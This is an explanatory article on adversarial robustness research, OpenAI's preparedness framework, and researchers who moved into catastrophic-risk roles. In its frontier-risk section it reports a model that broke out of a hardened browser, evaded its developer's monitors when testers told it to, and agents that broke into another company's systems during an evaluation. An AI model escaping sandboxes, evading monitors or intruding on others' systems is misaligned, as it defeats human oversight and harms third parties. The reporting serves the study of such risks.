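# Robustness researchers who moved into frontier-risk and preparedness roles

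## What are robustness research and frontier-risk work?

Robustness research is a branch of machine learning that studies how trained models behave on inputs unlike their training data, including inputs altered to fool them. Frontier-risk work is a newer field concerned with catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Catastrophic risk is the chance that these models cause or enable harm on the scale of mass death or large economic damage, up to human extinction. In recent years, several researchers known for robustness have taken frontier-risk posts at companies, government institutes and nonprofits. People in both fields test systems by attacking them and share some vocabulary, but the fields began with different questions.

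### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image classifiers fail by changing images in ways a person could hardly perceive. They found each change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different data, so an attacker might not need access to the target network.

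*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that can be illustrated with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and decides by which side of a boundary the score falls on. For example, such a classifier might have 1,000 inputs, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, and give a picture a score 0.2 above the boundary. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.03 can lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative weight by that amount. Each change takes only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 off the score, but all 1,000 together take off 0.3, which puts the score 0.1 below the boundary, on the wrong side.

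Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01. The number of inputs matters just as much. With 10 inputs instead of 1,000, the attack shifts the score by only 0.003. Images have thousands of inputs or more, so an attacker can combine many tiny changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the idea to build an attack on deep networks called the fast gradient sign method. For each input number, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then moves every number by the same small amount in the direction that does. When they changed each pixel in a standard set of handwritten digits by a quarter of its range, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

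The attack works, but the theory behind it is less well supported. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a deep network behaves linearly between a normal input and its adversarial version, and found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The 1,000-input example therefore shows how small changes can add up, but not how much of the weakness of real deep networks comes from that.

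### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train the model on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this in a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
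- δ is the alteration that the attacker adds to x.
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε limits the size of the alteration. In the most common version, no single input number may change by more than ε.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- E is the average over the data.

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the permitted alteration to each input that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents the training, which chooses parameters that keep the average loss low under these alterations. In the linear example, the worst permitted alteration always reduces a picture's lead by 0.3, so adversarial training treats the picture with a lead of 0.2 as a mistake, although the classifier labels the unaltered picture correctly. Training can fix this by widening the picture's lead beyond 0.3 or by shrinking the weights so that the attack reduces the lead by less.

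Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small fast-gradient-sign steps and moves the input back inside the limit after each one. They restarted this search from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image, and the searches kept ending at similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack using the same gradient information would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. Those results are from 2017, but the problem remains, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same phenomenon.

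This improves adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when someone is trying to make it fail. Robustness is always defined relative to a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker wants a wrong label, knows the network's parameters and can change each pixel by up to ε. A network that withstands this attacker may still fail against one who rotates the picture. It may also fail against a better attack within the same limits, since stopping one method of attack doesn't show that a defence will stop others. Researchers therefore use adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence with attacks designed specifically against it. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited other researchers to break them.

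### Distribution shift

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Mądry (2023) gave an example from ChatGPT in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. A user asked which weighs more, a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold, and ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, probably because its training data contained many copies of the classic riddle, which compares one pound of each.

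One response is out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data so that nobody relies blindly on the model's answer. The simplest detector comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term and describes the method as still hard to beat.

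The detector uses probabilities that most classifiers already produce. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The detector flags an input if the highest of these probabilities is low. Suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and horse, and its operator flags any input whose highest probability is below 0.8.

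| Input | Scores | Highest probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a cat | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | No flag |
| Unfamiliar object | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | Flag |
| Unfamiliar object, all scores ten times larger | 20, 15, 10 | 0.99 | No flag |

The detector correctly leaves the cat photo unflagged. It catches the first unfamiliar object but misses the second, even though the two objects' scores have the same order and proportions. The last row is a realistic case. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common type of network almost always gives high-confidence answers once an input is far enough from the training data. Such a network is linear in pieces, so along a straight line away from the data, the gaps between the scores eventually grow in proportion to distance, and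 softmax turns a large gap into near certainty.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that a digit classifier's average confidence was 91% when they fed it random noise. Their detector was still useful there because real digits usually scored higher. Given one real digit and one patch of noise, it ranked them correctly about 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did much worse when the new data differed only slightly from the training data. For a grammatical tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, the detector distinguished newspaper words from weblog words only 61% of the time.

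### Frontier-risk work

OpenAI calls this work preparedness, meaning tracking, forecasting and guarding against catastrophic risks from its models. In October 2023 it announced a Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Mądry, to cover four initial categories of risk: individualised persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Other developers have written comparable policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include conditions for halting development and tests that do not underestimate the model's capabilities.

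OpenAI replaced the 2023 list in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it applied to its releases in September 2026. This version tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules and misuse investigations. It moved autonomous replication, along with nuclear and radiological threats, to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, does cover manipulation, as well as loss of control over a model.

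Frontier-risk work starts from a much broader threat model than robustness research does. The threat model describes who would cause a disaster, by what means, and what the AI model would contribute. OpenAI sets the threshold at "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (The companion document follows the law and starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.) To be tracked, a risk must also be measurable and new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021.

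OpenAI derives two thresholds from each threat model. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development, since it could do damage before it is released.

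Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would enable catastrophic harm. They try to get as much out of the model as a determined adversary could, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software. Automated tests come first, followed by slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, if the company wants more evidence. OpenAI treats any one result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

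A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a capable model from causing harm or being used for it. OpenAI's examples of safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse, monitoring use, and restricting access to trusted users. Its examples for a model that acts harmfully on its own include limits on what the model can access and oversight that can interrupt it. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are enough and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee. The company therefore evaluates its own safeguards at nearly every step, although it may bring in outside testers. It also reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, on conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change.

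The process faced its hardest case in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests writing exploits for known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, the testers built a second benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unreported ones. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer.

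The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that the company had not worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt, a two-week pause in some training. The pause was prompted partly by an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release by citing better resistance to misuse, better alignment and wider monitoring, and discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to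 try.

The arrangements are still changing. OpenAI has promised to revise the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the *Financial Times* reported the Preparedness team's disbandment in July, but that OpenAI says the team remains.

Some of this is robustness work. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, closely resembles an adversarial example, and OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model. But a refusal test comes after somebody has decided that the model's help would be dangerous, and that decision rests on tests of what the model can do. Astra scored 100% at writing exploits, which was a concern because the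 model had succeeded, whereas a classifier that mislabels an altered image of a panda is a concern because it has failed. Robustness researchers study when a model fails, while much frontier-risk work is about what happens when it succeeds. A researcher can spend years on the first question without taking any view on the second, since a fragile model can be far too weak to cause a catastrophe, and a reliable one can be dangerous because it is reliable.

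## Who made the move, and what could explain it?

A researcher counts as having moved from robustness to frontier risk if they first did well-known work on adversarial robustness or distribution shift and later took a post whose stated remit includes catastrophic AI risk. Each condition excludes prominent people. Geoffrey Irving meets the second condition because he became a research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute in February 2024, but Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, introduces him as best known for debate, a method in alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Robustness researchers who stayed in ordinary university or industry jobs don't meet the second condition.

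### The ten researchers

We can infer more about a person from some posts than from others. Someone who founds an organisation to reduce the risk of extinction chose that purpose, which is hard to explain unless they take the risk seriously. The head of an existing team takes on a remit that somebody else wrote. A board member can block a company's decisions without doing the daily work or giving up another career. A researcher inside a company may be continuing the same research for a new employer.

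| Researcher | Robustness work | Later post | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Adversarial training (2017) | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI, October 2023 to July 2024; has since left the company | Leading a team |
| Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela | Co-edited the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) | Took over Preparedness at OpenAI in July 2024; stepped down by April 2025 | Leading a team |
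| Dan Hendrycks | Baseline for out-of-distribution detection (2016); robustness benchmarks | Executive director, Center for AI Safety, since 2022 | Leading an organisation |
| Zico Kolter | Training classifiers that provably withstand small alterations (2017) | OpenAI board member since August 2024; chairs its Safety and Security Committee | Overseeing |
| Nicholas Carlini | Attacks that broke many published defences (2018) | Researcher, Anthropic, since March 2025 | Research inside an organisation |
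| Yarin Gal | Measuring a network's uncertainty, which helps to spot unfamiliar inputs | Research director, UK Frontier AI Taskforce and its successor, from September 2023; now an adviser | Leading research, then advising |
| Nicolas Papernot | First practical attacks on deep networks whose parameters the attacker cannot see | Co-director, Canadian AI Safety Institute research programme, since December 2024 | Leading a programme |
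| Jacob Steinhardt | Defences with proven guarantees (2018) | Co-founder and chief executive, Transluce, since October 2024 | Leading an organisation |
| Adam Gleave | Attacks on game-playing systems, including superhuman ones | Co-founder and chief executive, FAR.AI, since 2022 | Leading an organisation |
| David Krueger | Training method meant to cope with distribution shift (2020) | UK Frontier AI Taskforce, September 2023 to early 2024; founding chief executive of Evitable by January 2026 | Research inside an organisation, then leading one |

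The two heads of Preparedness meet the second condition, since OpenAI set up the team to deal with catastrophic risk. Neither stayed long. Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024) says that in July 2024 chief executive Sam Altman announced that Mądry was moving to a research project and that Quiñonero-Candela and Lilian Weng, another OpenAI executive, would take over in the meantime. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Quiñonero-Candela then gave up the role to become a self-described "intern" on a healthcare team. Mądry eventually left the company to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*. OpenAI made at least the first change itself, and people leave management for many reasons, so these departures don't establish that either researcher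 lost interest in catastrophic risk.

Hendrycks also qualifies, although the Center for AI Safety describes its subject as "societal-scale risks", a phrase that covers catastrophe. In 2023 Krueger initiated a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside "other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hendrycks said the work focuses on estimating whether AI could make a bioweapon or carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. One of its tests gives a model photographs of a virologist's bench and asks what to do next.

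Kolter's committee oversees how OpenAI manages risk, according to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026. A report on the appointment by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), adds that the committee has the final say on releasing new models. Kolter also runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and advises Gray Swan AI, a security company he co-founded.

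*FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* describes Gleave's organisation in general terms, but FAR.AI has tested a Chinese model's safeguards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gleave also served as an adviser and board member at ARC Evals, now called METR, according to ARC Evals' *Adam Gleave*, and the case that he made the move rests partly on that role. The UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described ARC Evals' purpose as assessing catastrophic risks from frontier systems.

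Papernot, Steinhardt and Carlini qualify as having made the move only if their remits are read generously. *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (Brooks, 2024) announced Papernot's post at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) gives the programme's purpose as understanding, detecting and mitigating "risks associated with advanced AI systems", which includes catastrophe without naming it. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* gives Transluce's mission as steering the development of AI for the public good, which is vaguer still. Steinhardt still qualifies because MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists dangerous-capability evaluations among Steinhardt's mentoring subjects in *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*.

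Carlini's job is the hardest to classify. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) describes it as a year at Anthropic continuing research on adversarial machine learning, which need not involve catastrophe. The year has passed and Carlini is still there. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted a 2026 report that Carlini was to meet US officials with the heads of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its Safeguards group, during a dispute over export controls on the company's strongest models. That places Carlini close to Anthropic's frontier-risk work but doesn't establish what the job is. A stricter rule that required the remit to name catastrophe or something equivalent would exclude all three.

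The doubt about Gal is whether the research counts as robustness work. The institute's remit clearly covers frontier risk, since Hogarth lists among its subjects chemical, biological and cyber misuse and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves, deceive people and build more powerful AI. But Gal's University of Oxford page lists Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, first among Gal's fields. This work belongs under distribution shift because using high uncertainty to identify unfamiliar inputs is a form of out-of-distribution detection. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow* also gives the subject of Gal's fellowship as "safe and robust AI".

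Official pages also disagree about Gal's present role. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute, whose staff page, *Yarin Gal*, still lists Gal as research director. Gal's Oxford page describes that job as a former one and gives the current role as expert adviser. The Oxford page is probably right, because the institute's description of its leadership names a different research director and doesn't mention Gal. Krueger's title is uncertain as well. Center for AI Policy's *David Krueger* calls Krueger a former research director at the institute, but the government's first report gives that title to Gal and says only that Krueger would be "working with the Taskforce". Krueger qualifies either way, since Evitable exists to confront societal-scale risks and end the race to build superintelligent AI.

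### Four explanations

According to the robustness-first explanation, working on robustness made the researcher worry about catastrophe. They might have reasoned that if years of effort can't stop an image classifier from failing under tiny changes, nobody should expect to control a far more capable system. If this explanation is right, the researcher should have said little about catastrophe before doing the robustness work, and should cite that work when explaining the worry. The worry should also follow results in robustness research. In 2018 Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner showed that most of the defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year did not work. If broken defences are enough to cause alarm, researchers should have begun expressing it soon afterwards, years before ChatGPT. The alarm should also have been widespread, because everyone in the field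 could see the same defences fail.

Under the concern-first explanation, the researcher was already worried about catastrophe and chose robustness, or used it, for that reason. Krueger gives this kind of account in *David Krueger*, a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The profile quotes Krueger as having entered AI out of worry about its effects on society, and existential risk in particular. A statement about catastrophe from before the researcher's first robustness paper would be decisive evidence. Such a researcher need not change their mind before moving, and takes a frontier-risk post when one becomes available or founds an organisation if none does. Colleagues who came to robustness for other reasons, such as computer security or medical imaging, have no particular reason to share the concern.

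One possible explanation is that rapid progress in AI changed researchers' minds, in which case their specialty should hardly matter. We would then expect statements of concern to cluster after jumps in capability, people to name those capabilities as their reason, and researchers in unrelated fields to change their minds at about the same time. Christiano's statement fits this explanation, although Christiano isn't a robustness researcher. Christiano cites "the recent trajectory of capabilities" and the continued difficulty of alignment, and "now" sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had already founded a centre to study threats from AI models in 2021, so the change was in urgency. Hendrycks similarly told Schmidt Sciences that systems which could once barely do arithmetic had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical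 Olympiad by 2024.

The recruitment explanation is that institutions wanted the researcher's skills or standing and made an attractive offer. The researcher's beliefs need not have changed. If this is right, moves should follow the creation of posts, and researchers should cite resources, influence or freedom to publish as their reasons. They may say nothing about catastrophe before or after the move. Colleagues with similar skills should get similar offers, whatever they believe.

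There is good evidence of demand for senior machine learning researchers. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the UK Taskforce, its parent department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce reported that its team had more than 50 years of collective experience, and called such researchers "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". By January 2024 the total was 168 years, and Hogarth called this figure the institute's core performance measure. An employer that measures its performance this way has a reason to hire senior researchers even if they have never mentioned extinction risk.

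Companies also want particular skills. In its job advertisement for a *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, OpenAI asks for familiarity with detection systems in adversarial settings and gives evasion and distribution shift as examples, both standard subjects in robustness research. It also asks for "genuine interest in AI safety, alignment, and catastrophic risk prevention". OpenAI is therefore selecting for both concern and skill, so a successful applicant could fit both the concern-first and the recruitment explanation.

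This kind of overlap is probably common, because some explanations concern why a person believes AI could cause a catastrophe, while others concern why that person changed jobs in a particular year. Krueger's worry may go back more than a decade, but Krueger could not have joined the Taskforce before the government created it in 2023. Robustness work could also matter by giving a researcher the skills that got the job, regardless of its effect on their beliefs. In a mixed case, we can compare the causes by imagining each one removed in turn. If the researcher would have moved without the job offer but not without the worry, the worry mattered more.

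Timing alone can't show whether progress or recruitment explains the moves. Seven of the ten researchers took up their first post listed in the table between September 2023 and December 2024, soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, as the progress explanation predicts. But governments and companies created many of these posts in the same period, largely because AI was improving so quickly, so the recruitment explanation predicts the same cluster. The founders are more informative because nobody advertised the jobs at the head of the Center for AI Safety or FAR.AI, and both organisations date from 2022, before most of the new posts existed. But founders still need donors, whose interest in AI risk can also rise with progress.

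### How much a statement of belief can prove

The best evidence is a statement made at the time, especially one that commits the speaker to something. In March 2025, Carlini wrote of not expecting "full artificial general intelligence in the next 2-3 years", and added that if it looked possible a year later, the decision to work at a frontier company would probably need a complete re-evaluation. Readers can compare this with Carlini's later statements. Statements against the speaker's own interest are also stronger evidence. On joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, explicitly including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

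Accounts given years later are weaker evidence. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians about already fearing, around 2012, that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The Future of Life Institute's profile gives the same account, but it is also a later recollection by Krueger, not a document from 2012. Krueger now leads a campaign on this subject, and a campaigner may well remember early doubts about AI as firmer than they were. Krueger is still a likely concern-first case, which an early email, talk or blog post could confirm.

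A statement made for an employer is poor evidence of what the person believes, though it is good evidence of what the job involves. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), written for a US Senate forum, explains OpenAI's approach to catastrophic risk and mostly uses "we". A few months later Mądry gave a talk at Princeton, and his biography in Princeton Language and Intelligence's *AI Preparedness* describes his team's task in nearly the same words as *Frontier risk and preparedness*, in which OpenAI had announced the team. Mądry may have agreed with every word, but the two texts repeat one company's description of one job, so they shouldn't count as independent signs of personal concern.

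Silence is harder to interpret. Krueger told the parliamentarians that for most of Krueger's time in the field, extinction from AI was "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. If so, some of those who said nothing in 2015 were privately worried. But this reasoning could make anyone who stayed silent an early worrier, because it treats a lack of evidence as evidence. It is safer to record that a person said nothing and leave open what they believed. This also applies to people in office. 凤凰网 reported in September 2026 that Kolter had not commented publicly on a recent series of security incidents involving AI agents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about Kolter's position. A committee chair may keep quiet because of confidentiality or legal advice, so the silence doesn't show whether Kolter was alarmed.

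Changing incentives can also make researchers appear to have changed their minds. Krueger says that before about 2023, speaking about extinction could damage a career. Today, expressing interest in preventing catastrophe can help someone get a job, as OpenAI's advertisement shows. A researcher whose private view never changed might therefore have said nothing in 2018 and a good deal in 2024. Because new statements after ChatGPT could reflect either changed incentives or minds changed by progress, supporting the progress explanation requires examples of people who said beforehand that they were not worried and later explained what had changed.

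Finally, the table contains only people who moved, so it can't show whether robustness researchers were unusually likely to do so. If 10 of 200 well-known robustness researchers took frontier-risk posts, their rate would be 5%. The table would list the same ten people whether 100 or 20 of 2,000 equally prominent researchers in other specialties also moved. With 100, the rate in other specialties would also be 5%, and a background in robustness would have made no difference. With 20, it would be 1%, and robustness researchers would have been five times as likely to move.

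Employers also hired people from outside robustness research. The UK institute's three research directors in early 2024 were Gal, Irving and Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist. OpenAI later gave Mądry's old post to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Even if robustness researchers had moved at five times the rate of other researchers, the cause could still be either that their work frightened them or that it made them easier to hire.

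## Had concern about catastrophe already reached robustness research?

Concern about catastrophe had reached robustness research by 2016 at the latest. In June of that year, a group that included people already in touch with organisations worried about superintelligent AI published a research agenda, and distribution shift was one of its five problems. This was more than seven years before Mądry took charge of Preparedness. A funder with the same worry later paid for robustness research at several universities, including Mądry's. This complicates the robustness-first explanation, because a robustness researcher who came to fear catastrophe after 2016 could have got the idea from a colleague or a funder.

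### Distribution shift as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about preventing accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its six authors, who included Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They argued that a system can have the right goal and still do harm in a situation its training didn't cover. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap. A more powerful agent might overload a power grid because it was wrongly confident that one area was short of electricity.

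This confidence is a large part of the danger. Safety checks often rely on trained models too, so unfamiliar conditions can make these checks fail without anyone noticing. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted systems that often perform well in new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or request human input.

Importance weighting, one standard remedy, shows how far the field was from providing this. If p₀(x) is how common an input is in training and p\*(x) is how common it is in use, developers count each training example p\*(x)/p₀(x) times. Suppose noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech system's 10,000 training examples but half of what it hears in use. Each noisy recording then counts 50 times and each clean one about half a time. The 100 noisy recordings carry half the total weight, so a few odd ones can distort the result. If the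 training set had no noisy recordings, there would be nothing to reweight. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings. Developers can't test this without labelled examples from the new setting, and if it is wrong, the system fails without warning.

Adversarial examples had a smaller place in the agenda, under "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. If a neural network does the scoring, an agent might find situations that the network wrongly rates very highly, much as an attacker finds an image that a classifier gets wrong. The AI system itself takes the attacker's role, with no malicious human involved. The authors suggested adversarial training, among other defences.

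The paper says much less about catastrophe in the sense of mass death. It uses "catastrophic" for events such as a robot helicopter hitting the ground. It mentions superintelligent agents mainly to argue that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to needless speculation. The conclusion calls small accidents "a very concrete threat" and describes the risk of larger ones as harder to gauge but worth preparing for. The paper does present its approach as likely to be useful against risks "both short- and long-term". Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, took the same position and described most earlier discussion of AI risk as very hypothetical.

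Some of the authors were closer to the people having that earlier discussion than the text suggests. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a post for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, described four of them as the funder's friends and technical advisers, and recommended the paper as a guide to the research it would most like to support. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Amodei and Steinhardt joined Karnofsky in 2013 to meet the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. That was two years before Amodei published the speech-recognition work that the 2016 paper cites in its discussion of distribution shift. So at least Amodei had heard the case for worrying about catastrophe before drawing that lesson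 about robustness, although the meeting doesn't prove that he accepted it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have kept catastrophe in the background because its authors thought practical problems were more productive, as they said. They may also have had their audience in mind. Introducing its 2016 interview *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, the Future of Life Institute remarked that far fewer AI researchers wanted to think about long-term risks than about short-term ones. A machine learning researcher could take up distribution shift from the paper without forming any opinion on extinction.

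Some of the ten researchers who later moved were already connected to the paper. Steinhardt was an author, and David Krueger gave detailed feedback. The authors also thanked Ian Goodfellow, who had helped explain adversarial examples in 2014, and cited Yarin Gal's method for estimating a network's uncertainty, though a citation doesn't imply personal contact.

### From smarter-than-human agents to birds and bicycles

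Within eight months, robustness researchers were publicly linking their work to the safety of superhuman AI. Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four others wrote OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (February 2017), which has a section on why these examples give "some traction" on AI safety. People who study AI safety, they wrote, usually think about how to ensure that agents much more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intend. Adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms already behave in ways nobody intended. The piece does not predict a catastrophe. It was also a company blog post that ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, so it is weak evidence of what Papernot or anyone else privately feared.

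The following year the two groups worked together on a contest, presented in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). The team was five researchers at Google Brain (Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Goodfellow) and Christiano, by then at OpenAI. They thought the usual threat model, in which an attacker makes small changes to a known picture, was far too narrow. By their calculation, a typical limit lets the attacker choose from at most 32 of the 256 possible values for each pixel, or one in eight. For a picture of 229 × 229 pixels (52,441 in total), the attacker can therefore reach only (1/8)^52,441 of all possible pictures.

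In the contest, attackers could submit any picture, including new photographs and computer-generated images. The defender's model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers could inspect its code and parameters. If at least three human judges agreed that a picture clearly showed a bird and the model called it a bicycle, the defence was broken. A model could abstain on every attack, but the organisers also required it to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

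A single confident mistake was enough to lose. That is an unusually strict standard for machine learning, where researchers normally report average accuracy. Brown and colleagues justified it with everyday cases rather than with systems so powerful that one failure is too many, though it would suit someone with that worry too. Their example of a catastrophic error was a self-driving car that confidently fails to see a pedestrian, and a milder example was a home assistant that texts a private message to the wrong person.

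The full contest seems never to have started. The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. On one of its two tasks, a small network trained by Mądry's method scored 19.6% against one attack and zero against the other two. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model for the other task that scored 100% against all three. The project page, Google Brain's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still lists that entry as awaiting verification and the main contest as in preparation. Success in the warm-up would have meant little by itself, because Brown and colleagues had shown that a few lines of code that added random noise and hid the model's probabilities could stop two of the three attacks.

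Among the authors, Christiano had the clearest record of writing about long-term risk, in *Concrete Problems* and a series of informal essays on controlling AI. Goodfellow had touched on it in the OpenAI post. Neither the paper nor Brown and Olsson's (2018) announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, contains any view on the subject from Brown, Olsson, Carlini or Zhang, and sharing a byline with Christiano isn't evidence of one. Brown later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, Olah and others. Olsson went to Open Philanthropy and began investigating grants, including the largest one for robustness.

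### The grants

Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million over three years to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for Mądry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The grant was part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Olsson and Daniel Dewey, whom Amodei and colleagues had thanked in 2016, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said its mission would stay the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

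The MIT grant probably dates from about 2021. It came after September 2018, when Olsson was still at Google Brain, and similar grants cluster in that year. Cihang Xie's first award was in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz*, and Robin Jia's was in August, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California*. (Good Ventures is a foundation that lists grants recommended by Open Philanthropy.)

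| Recipient | Institution | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
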